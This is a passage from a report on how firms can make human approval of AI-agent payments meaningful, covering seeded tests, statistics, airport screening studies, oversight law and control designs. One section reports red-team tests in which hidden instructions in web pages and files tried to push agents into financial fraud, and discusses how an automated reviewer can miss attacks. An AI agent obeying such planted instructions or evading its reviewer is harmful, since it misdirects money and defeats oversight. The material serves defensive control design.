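A combination of signs can still justify a closer look. If a manager approved a payment to a new bank account in three seconds without opening anything, someone should ask why. This fits the audit standard, under which it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works.

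### Putting faulty payments in the queue

A firm can measure its approvers' catch rate by putting seeded test payments, which are deliberately faulty requests, into the approval queue with no money at risk. Creating the faulty requests itself is the surest way for the firm to know which payments are bad. Anthropic ran the same kind of test in its study of 1,053 testers when it swapped one permission request for a dangerous command. There seems to be no published study of seeded tests on people who approve supplier payments, so a firm would have to adapt the method from other fields.

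A firm that tests its approvers with planted faults should start with the ways it could lose money. In the carton example, the test might use a company with a similar name, an invoice the firm has already paid, a false delivery count or a changed account number. Every fault needs a clue that the approver could find during normal work. If the false account number appears on the screen, on the invoice and in the vendor master, and the firm has kept neither the old number nor a phone number for the supplier, a miss results from the firm's incomplete records and doesn't show that the manager failed to check.

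The firm should report the results separately for each type of fault. Suppose it runs 40 tests. In 20 of them the fault is visible on the approval screen, and in the other 20 managers can find it only by checking the account number against other evidence. If managers caught 14 of the first 20 and none of the second, the overall catch rate of 35% would not show that nobody was checking account numbers.

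A firm can test the approver alone by inserting the fault after the agent has finished. Emailing a forged invoice to the agent's mailbox is closer to a real fraud, but it tests the agent and the approver together. The agent may stop many of these invoices before the approver sees them, so the firm needs to run more tests of this kind to learn much about the approver.

To keep the money safe, the software should refuse to send a test payment whatever the approver decides, and the account number on it should belong to the firm in case that block fails. A test should not change a real supplier's stored details, because the firm might then pay a genuine invoice to the wrong account. Someone outside the approval process should keep the list of tests and tell any manager who refuses one that it was a test, before the manager alerts the bank or the police. The firm needs no special arrangement for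 a manager who phones the supplier, because the supplier can truthfully say that its account has not changed, which exposes the fault.

Afterwards, the firm has to remove the tests from its accounts. If its agent learns from past approvals, the firm also has to remove them from the approval history. Otherwise, the agent may treat a false account number as acceptable because a manager approved it.

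Staff can know that the firm runs tests, as long as they can't tell which payments are tests. Round amounts, an unfamiliar creator's name or a predictable test date, such as the first Monday of the month, would reveal them. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year for the same reason. Where a payment needs two approvals, the firm should record both decisions, because only the tests that both managers approve would have cost it money had they been real.

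### How many tests are enough?

If managers catch 14 of 40 seeded faults, their measured catch rate is 35%. Another 40 faults might have given a different figure, so the firm needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives it as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p at 0.35 and n at 40, the range runs from roughly 22% to 50%. The firm can be fairly sure that its managers do not catch most faults of this kind, but it can't tell whether they catch a quarter or nearly half.

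A perfect score needs the same caution. Suppose the managers catch all 30 of 30 tests. If their true miss rate were 10%, they would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of doing so. Statisticians commonly rule out a rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so a miss rate of up to about 10% remains plausible. In general, when nobody misses any of n tests, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3/n.

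| Seeded tests | Plausible catch rate if managers catch 35% | Plausible miss rate if managers catch them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% to 57% | up to 14% |
| 40 | 22% to 50% | up to 7% |
| 100 | 26% to 45% | up to 3% |
| 400 | 30% to 40% | up to 0.7% |

Showing that a change has helped takes more tests than most firms would expect. A firm needs about 170 tests before the change and another 170 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 35% to 50%. With only 40 tests each time, a rise from 14 catches to 18 could easily be luck.

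The firm also has to count false alarms. Managers who catch 35% of the tests can tell them from sound payments fairly well if they question only 3% of sound payments (a d′ of about 1.5), but not at all if they question 35% of sound payments.

Testing approvers with planted faulty requests may change how they behave. If a firm handles 10,000 payments a year and 20 are bad, adding 40 tests triples the share of faulty requests from 0.2% to 0.6%. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so approvers may do somewhat better during testing than they would without it. At a firm with 500,000 payments a year, 40 tests would barely change the share.

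### What airport screening shows

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. In a method called threat image projection, their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected weapon, the machine immediately shows whether it was a test image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Some test images are much easier than others, so a screener with few tests may score well by luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown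 formula,

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of one k times as long. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Four times as many would raise it to about 0.9, the level that is ideal when a score has consequences for the person. In the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 tests, and no screener had that many.

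If payment approvers differ from one another about as much as these screeners did, 40 tests each would give a reliability of only about 0.4, meaning that more than half of the variation in their scores would be due to luck. A firm that runs 40 tests across ten managers can estimate how well they do as a group, but it has no basis for ranking them or disciplining the lowest scorer.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. An earlier study they cite found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another, so this larger study is useful support for the link.

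But screeners found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items. In other research at an international airport, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic, and an artificial-looking image is easier to spot. A firm's catch rate on seeded payments probably also overstates how well its approvers catch real faults, especially if the person inventing the test faults is less skilled than a criminal. Easy tests also push everyone's score toward 100%, which hides the differences between people. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large collection of test items that represent what screeners actually have to find.

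It is less clear that the tests make screeners better. The average score rose over the four years, and screeners may have learned to find weapons. But they may also have come to recognize the test images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Training and changes in personnel could have contributed too. Buser and colleagues could not separate these causes, and they had no comparison group without tests. The breast-screening and visual-search experiments on planted targets had mixed results, so a firm should adopt seeded payments to measure its approvers, without counting on them to improve the approvers' performance.

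Airports also test far more often than a payment team could. At this one, 2.9% of bag images contained a test. At the same rate, a firm with 2,000 payments a day would run 58 tests a day, and checking them would take nearly five hours at five minutes each.

Instant feedback also carries a risk. Screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that it contained no test. A manager who questions a payment and is told "that wasn't a test" could likewise assume the payment is safe, even though only a real payment could cost the firm money.

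### What the law means by meaningful review

Some laws treat a decision differently when a person takes part in it, so regulators have had to define what counts as real human review. UK data protection law applies extra safeguards to significant decisions about a person if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The current provisions took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

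The UK regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
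- take into account the relevant data behind the decision

The criteria apply to every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The ICO also tells organizations to record how the person was involved. That record would need more than a name and a time to show that the last criterion was met.

The ICO applied this idea to employers that use software to score job applicants. Most believed their managers were making the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who can see every applicant's answers but concentrates on those the software has marked green, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. A manager who studies the payments an agent has flagged but clicks through those marked "matched" is doing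 much the same.

The consultation on the draft closed on May 29, 2026, according to ICO (2026), and no final version appears to have followed yet. The rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so they don't apply to paying a packaging company for cartons. They could apply to payroll, since one of ICO's examples is a factory worker whose pay an algorithm sets for each shift. Another of its examples is an automatic freeze on someone's bank account because of suspected fraud.

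Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system.

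The Act goes further for one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features. It generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than dual authorization at many firms, where the second manager can see that the first has approved.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards needed for compliance were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The rules are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

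*Annex III* does not list ordinary company payments, so the rules would not cover the manufacturer buying cartons. The nearest entries are systems that judge a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. A welfare agency that lets an agent decide who gets paid would probably fall under the rules.

Even where these rules apply, they don't set a minimum catch rate. A manager could have the authority, training and time to refuse a payment and still miss 26 of 40 seeded faults. Knowing about automation bias may not help much either when the agent raises no alert, as Skitka's flight-simulator study suggested. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on the companies that supply AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes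 of the bias. For payments, the firm that uses the agent controls much of that context, including how many requests each manager receives and whether the agent's verdict appears before the evidence.

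## Which changes make approval more reliable, and what do they cost?

A firm that uses a payment agent controls how many requests its managers receive, what evidence they see and how long it has to recover the money. Five changes use that control. No published experiment appears to have tested any of them on agent-initiated payments, so the best evidence comes from government payment offices, coding agents and the fraud cases. The cost comparisons use the earlier example of a firm whose agents prepare 2,000 payments a day, or 500,000 a year, 50 of them bad. Each approver costs the firm $100,000 a year and can check 72 payments a day at five minutes each.

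### Send people fewer and riskier payments

Software can release routine payments itself and send people only those with a new payee, a changed bank account or an unusual amount. The approver then has more time for each payment and sees a higher share of bad ones. To decide which payments deserve a person's time, the firm can work out the smallest amount at which a check pays for itself:

smallest amount = cost of the check ÷ (share of such payments that are bad × catch rate)

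A five-minute check costs this firm about $5.56. If one payment in 10,000 is bad and the check catches every bad one, it is worthwhile only for payments above roughly $56,000, so it isn't worthwhile for the $48,200 carton invoice. But if the supplier's bank account has just changed, and 1 in 100 payments to changed accounts is bad, a 20-minute check that catches 80% of those costs about $22 and is worthwhile for any payment above about $2,800. A single dollar threshold would waste time on large routine payments and miss smaller risky ones.

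Reviewing the largest payments covers a lot of money quickly, because a few large payments often make up much of the total. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) describes a plan to do this at the Columbus, Ohio, office of the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the US military's contractors. The office handled about 78,000 vouchers, or payment requests, a month. A review team of 6.5 full-time staff picked about 1,500 of them by judgment, covering 6.5% of the money. The office proposed to review every manually prepared voucher of $500,000 or more and only a sample of the rest, and it expected the same team to cover more than 53% of the money.

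GAO refused permission, partly because the threshold seemed to be based on the number of available staff rather than the risk the government could accept. A firm makes the same mistake if it sets its threshold by how many payments its managers can review in a spare half hour. A threshold that covers most of the money also doesn't necessarily cover most of the fraud. With a $500,000 threshold, the first Mississippi Silicon wire, for $250,030, would have reached a reviewer only if it had been randomly selected.

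Losses on small payments can also add up. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 daily payments are below $5,000 and average $1,200, for a total of $450 million a year. If the agent overpays them by 1%, the firm loses $4.5 million, almost twice what all 50 bad payments would cost, and no manager sees any of these payments. A criminal who learns the threshold can also split a large invoice into small ones to avoid review. The software should therefore add up payments by supplier and by bank account, since one account may collect money under several suppliers' names. It should also send people a few payments at random for review.

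Much of the advice published in 2026 favors tiers of this kind. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest requiring a person to approve an agent's transactions above certain thresholds, with a manual override. They cite Singapore's new framework for AI agents, under which organizations should define the important checkpoints that need human approval. Anthropic has gone further in replacing individual approvals, announcing in October that auto mode, its automated reviewer, would become the default in most Claude apps.

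Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that people can't be the only safeguard when failures come quickly or in clusters, and that waiting for approval can leave cash in the wrong place. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they want organizations to prevent.

Selection fails when the software can't recognize the risk. On the 125 difficult actions in Turan's simulation, the software sent people every dangerous one only by also sending them nearly every safe one. A stronger language model improved this only modestly. A shorter queue doesn't guarantee better judgment either. In Yan's experiment, participants who received only the less routine requests blocked no more of the unwanted ones.

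### Approve a mandate instead of each payment

A manager can consider a mandate when no supplier is waiting for money. A fuller version of the carton mandate might look like this:

| Term | Fixed in advance | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The packaging supplier, at the account a manager confirmed by phone in January | Nothing |
| Purpose | Cartons ordered under the current contract | Which invoice lines count as cartons |
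| Price and quantity | $9.64 a carton, for no more cartons than the warehouse counted | What to do about damaged cartons |
| Amount | At most $50,000 a month | How to divide that among invoices |
| Time | Until December 31 | The day of payment, within the supplier's terms |
| Stops | Any change to the account, phone number or contract suspends the mandate | Whether an odd invoice deserves a question |

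If the warehouse counts 4,600 cartons, the agent can pay at most $44,344, even though the invoice is for $48,200. It can't pay a criminal's account. The worst it can do is overpay the real supplier, which will usually return the extra money to keep the firm's business. This assumes that the agent can't edit the warehouse count or the mandate, and that separate software enforces the limits.

Davidovic and Tourpe describe the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard in which fixed rules check each payment against a digitally signed mandate. The agent can only propose payments. If a forged email leads it to propose a different account, the rules reject the payment.

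Mandates take little time to maintain. If the firm has 750 regular suppliers and a manager spends half an hour a year on each mandate, the total is 375 hours, about a quarter of one approver's working year. Managers may also give a mandate more thought than a single payment, as Claude Code's users seem to give a plan more thought than a single action.

The main danger is a mandate that is too broad. Anthropic's automated reviewer ignores any standing permission that would let an agent run almost any code, because the agent's commands would then skip the review. Payment software could likewise refuse a mandate for "any approved supplier", because a criminal who got onto the list could be paid without separate approval. Narrow mandates can also add up to a large total. If each of the 750 mandates allows $50,000 a month, agents can spend $37.5 million a month without asking anyone, so the firm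 needs an overall limit as well.

Mandates also raise a legal difficulty. Under most payment rules, a bank should be able to trace an order to an instruction from the account holder, but under a mandate nobody gives an instruction for the particular payment. Davidovic and Tourpe consider the resulting questions about consent and liability unresolved.

Some firms buy from too many different suppliers for this to work. They could approve a weekly payment plan that shows the total, any new accounts and any other changes from the week before. With 10,000 payments a week, the manager would be judging the changes rather than each payment, so a false account added to the records months earlier would go unnoticed.

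### Give the approver evidence from outside the agent

A shorter queue doesn't help a manager tell a false account number from a real one. The manager needs information that the criminal didn't write and the agent didn't summarize. For a new or changed account, the most useful step is a call to a number the firm already had. The judges in the Apache case thought such a call would have exposed the fraud.

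The approval software can fetch the purchase order and the warehouse's count of the delivery directly from the systems where staff entered them. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that designers usually build agent software to present the agent's own processing on the agent's own terms.

Someone still has to be responsible for those records. GAO (1993), in its rules for federal payments, accepts that the official who certifies a payment often can't confirm in person that goods arrived. In that case, the official should know that someone else has that job. For the cartons, that person is the warehouse worker who counted them. The agent should be able to read the count but not change it.

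Once the firm has connected its systems, fetching records costs very little per payment. Phone calls cost much more because they take staff time. If each call takes 20 minutes, including looking up the number, reaching the right person and noting the result, ten calls a day take more than three hours. Calling about all 2,000 payments would take 111 full-time staff, so the firm has to reserve calls for new payees and changed accounts.

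Nobody has published figures on how often calls to confirm a supplier's new bank details catch fraud. If the firm calls only numbers already on file, a criminal can get around the rule by asking it to update the supplier's phone number, then sending new bank details a month later. The firm should treat a new phone number as seriously as a new bank account, and keep the old number on file.

The supplier may also have an agent that answers the phone. If that agent looks for the answer in a mailbox the criminal controls, it could confirm the false account. Reid and colleagues describe the more general problem that once a firm's agents deal with other organizations' agents, the firm can't put some of the controls it needs in place.

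### Let a separate program review every payment

An automated reviewer is a second program that can stop payments but not prepare them. It can read all 2,000 payments a day and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Anthropic's reviewer, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers, did equally well early and late in a session.

Tests with deliberate attacks give a better idea of what such a reviewer adds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of the ones it had missed before, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught before. A payment reviewer would probably also benefit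 from more context, such as a supplier's past accounts and prices.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could make agents take harmful actions, including financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts against Claude models succeeded with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because 19% of attacks succeeded when it had full access and about 6% when OpenAI's own automated reviewer was on.

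Those results come from coding agents and web browsing. In payments, the agent and the reviewer may both believe the same forged invoice. Suppose criminals send the firm 500 forged invoices a year, and the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, 5 invoices get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 32 invoices do, by the formula used earlier for two human approvers.

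Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, could easily be that closely correlated. Anthropic doesn't report how often its reviewer and the agent it checks make the same mistake. Buying the reviewer from a different company may help, but not much if both programs read the same email. It is probably more useful to give the reviewer the supplier's history instead of the agent's explanation. Ordinary code can reliably compare two account numbers, so the firm doesn't need a language model for that.

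The running cost seems low, since Anthropic has stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing. False alarms cost more because someone has to look at each one. A reviewer that wrongly holds 2% of sound payments creates 40 of these requests a day.

Firms also need to decide what happens when the automated reviewer blocks an unusual number of payments. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A payment team that copied this rule would flood its approvers with requests just when something was going wrong, and a criminal might trigger this on purpose. Holding the payments until someone has found the cause would be safer.

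### Check again after the money has gone

Some errors are cheaper to correct than to prevent, and US government offices have worked on that basis for decades. Under GAO's 1993 rules, someone must examine vouchers before payment, but for vouchers of up to $2,500 an agency may choose to examine just a statistical sample. The agency must show that sampling is cheaper by comparing the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining the sample plus the losses from errors the sample misses. Every voucher that isn't automatically examined must have a chance of being selected.

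The Defense Department's rulebook for payments, the *Financial Management Regulation* (2022), kept the $2,500 limit, although prices had roughly doubled since 1993. It also requires qualified statisticians to review the sampling plans.

GAO has allowed exceptions. In *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling*, it did not object to a request from the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, to pay utility bills first and sample them later, even above the limit. The agency had to give riskier bills more attention and monitor the results. Utility bills suit this method because they come from established companies every month, so the agency can correct an error on the next bill.

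The Columbus office's plan to sample contract payments of up to $500,000 was much riskier, and the office couldn't show how many errors sampling would miss. Its reviewers had found errors in 13.4% of the 15,021 vouchers they examined over ten months. But they had chosen the vouchers by judgment and counted only the first error on each, so GAO concluded that nobody could apply that rate to the vouchers they hadn't examined.

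A private firm can set its own limits, but its sample can still miss rare errors. If this firm examines 16 released payments a day, it will examine 4,000 in a year. Even if all 4,000 are sound, up to 0.075% of the unexamined payments could plausibly be bad, or about 365 a year. The sample is much better at finding common errors. If the agent were misreading 1% of invoices, the sample would include about 40 misread ones.

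Daily reconciliation covers every payment. Software compares the bank's list of outgoing payments with the approved amounts and a protected copy of the suppliers' account numbers. A similar check revealed Citibank's Revlon error the next morning. Reconciliation won't reveal a false account number that is already in the protected copy. To catch one, the firm can send each supplier a notice on the day of payment with the amount and the last digits of the account, using contact details it had before any recent change. A supplier who doesn't recognize the account can then object within hours, rather than two months later as Energoprom did.

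Finding an error quickly matters only if the firm can still get the money back. The firm can hold payments to new accounts for two days. It needn't lose early-payment discounts by doing so, because an agent can prepare an invoice for payment the day it arrives, and suppliers who offer discounts commonly allow ten days. The firm can also let agents pay from an account that holds only enough money for two days of payments, and refill it after each reconciliation.

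Davidovic and Tourpe recommend ways to interrupt an agent's payments in stages, for example by stopping payments to one supplier before stopping payments to all of them. A single switch for the whole system could fail, or an attacker could use it to prevent the firm from paying anybody.

Checks made after payment are easy to neglect because nobody is waiting for the result. US agencies could make some supplier payments, usually of up to $25,000, before confirming delivery if they checked afterwards. GAO noted that some agencies had failed to complete those checks. A firm could prevent this by having its software stop releasing payments in a category once the checks on that category fall a week behind.

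### Who answers for a wrong release?

All five changes either reduce the number of payments that carry a manager's name or make that name mean less. An approver who expects to answer for a payment has a reason to look at it, and an auditor knows whom to question. Without that accountability, everyone can blame the software, as some managers in the "AI employee" experiment were inclined to do.

US federal law attaches more serious consequences to a signature than most companies do. An official who certifies an improper payment must personally repay it unless GAO or the agency grants relief. The Defense Department's rules presume the official was negligent. Someone who certifies a batch is liable for every payment in it that nobody had certified individually. A later signature doesn't reduce the first official's responsibility, which should discourage officials from relying on each other.

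But holding approvers liable doesn't give them time to check payments, and signing without checking changes who is blamed without reducing the loss. At the 14% catch rate used earlier, this firm still loses $2.1 million a year on payments that an approver signed.

GAO's rules acknowledge that officials usually can't examine each transaction personally, and GAO warns that certification may become "too routine" if officials simply trust the system. Officials remain liable, but they can meet their duty by having good reasons to believe the controls work, including results from specially designed test transactions. An official who relies in good faith on an approved sampling plan doesn't have to repay a bad voucher that the sample missed, provided the agency has tried to recover the money.

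A firm can adopt the same arrangement by naming one person responsible for the release rules and the automated reviewer. That person needs the authority to stop all payments, because without it the role is only a new rubber stamp. The firm should judge the person by whether the tests ran and whether anyone fixed the faults the tests found.

This answers the objection for routine payments, where the old signature did little, but not in every case. A second signature can deter a dishonest employee even if the second person rarely checks, because the employee can't know when they will. The firm should therefore still require two people to create a mandate or change a supplier's account.

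Outside the firm, responsibility is less clear. Davidovic and Tourpe note that existing rules make it hard to distinguish an unauthorized payment from user carelessness when an agent invents a detail and misdirects the money. The user, the payment company and the model's developer could all dispute the loss. Until courts or lawmakers settle this, a firm should assume it will bear the loss, and try to agree in its vendor contract on how to split it.

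### The same 2,000 payments, redesigned

With all five changes in place, about 50 of the firm's 2,000 daily payments go to a person for approval before release. The other 1,950 fit a mandate or a low-risk rule, match the order and delivery records, and pass the automated review. The numbers in this table are assumptions that a firm would have to replace with its own.

| Work for people | Number a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
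|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to new or changed accounts | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Other payments that the rules or the reviewer hold | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| Random sample of released payments | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Seeded test payments | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Mandates to write or renew | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | | | 710 |

Two people working six hours each have 720 minutes. The 50 held payments get just over ten minutes each on average, compared with 11 seconds if one person had to approve every payment. For a new or changed account, two people split the 20 minutes. One phones the supplier, and the other compares the account with older correspondence before hearing the result of the call.

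Suppose that 35 of the year's 50 bad payments go to a new or changed account, 10 have a wrong amount or repeat an earlier payment, and 5 look routine. Under the rules, all 35 go to the two approvers, who together catch 80% of them, or 28. The reviewer holds 8 of the 10 wrong or repeated payments, and people stop 6 of those 8. The 5 that look routine go out. In total, the firm stops 34 of the 50 bad payments and saves about $1.6 million.

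The work needs a third person to cover holidays and busy days, so staff cost $300,000 a year. If 15 of the held payments each day lead to a question for a supplier or colleague, at $100 per question, that adds $375,000. The total is $675,000 a year before software, and the firm recovers that amount if it stops about 14 bad payments. Even if the estimate is too optimistic and half of the false accounts are already in the firm's records and look routine, the firm would still stop about 20.

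Even in the shorter queue, only about 1 payment in 290 is bad. Adding two seeded tests a day, or 500 a year, raises the share of faulty requests to about 1 in 24 and lets the firm estimate its overall catch rate to within about four percentage points.

The arrangement is most likely to fail on a busy day. If the reviewer holds 200 payments instead of 40, checking them properly takes almost 27 hours, and the approvers will be tempted to give each one a minute. The firm has to decide beforehand that the held payments will wait until the next day, and tell its suppliers that this can happen.
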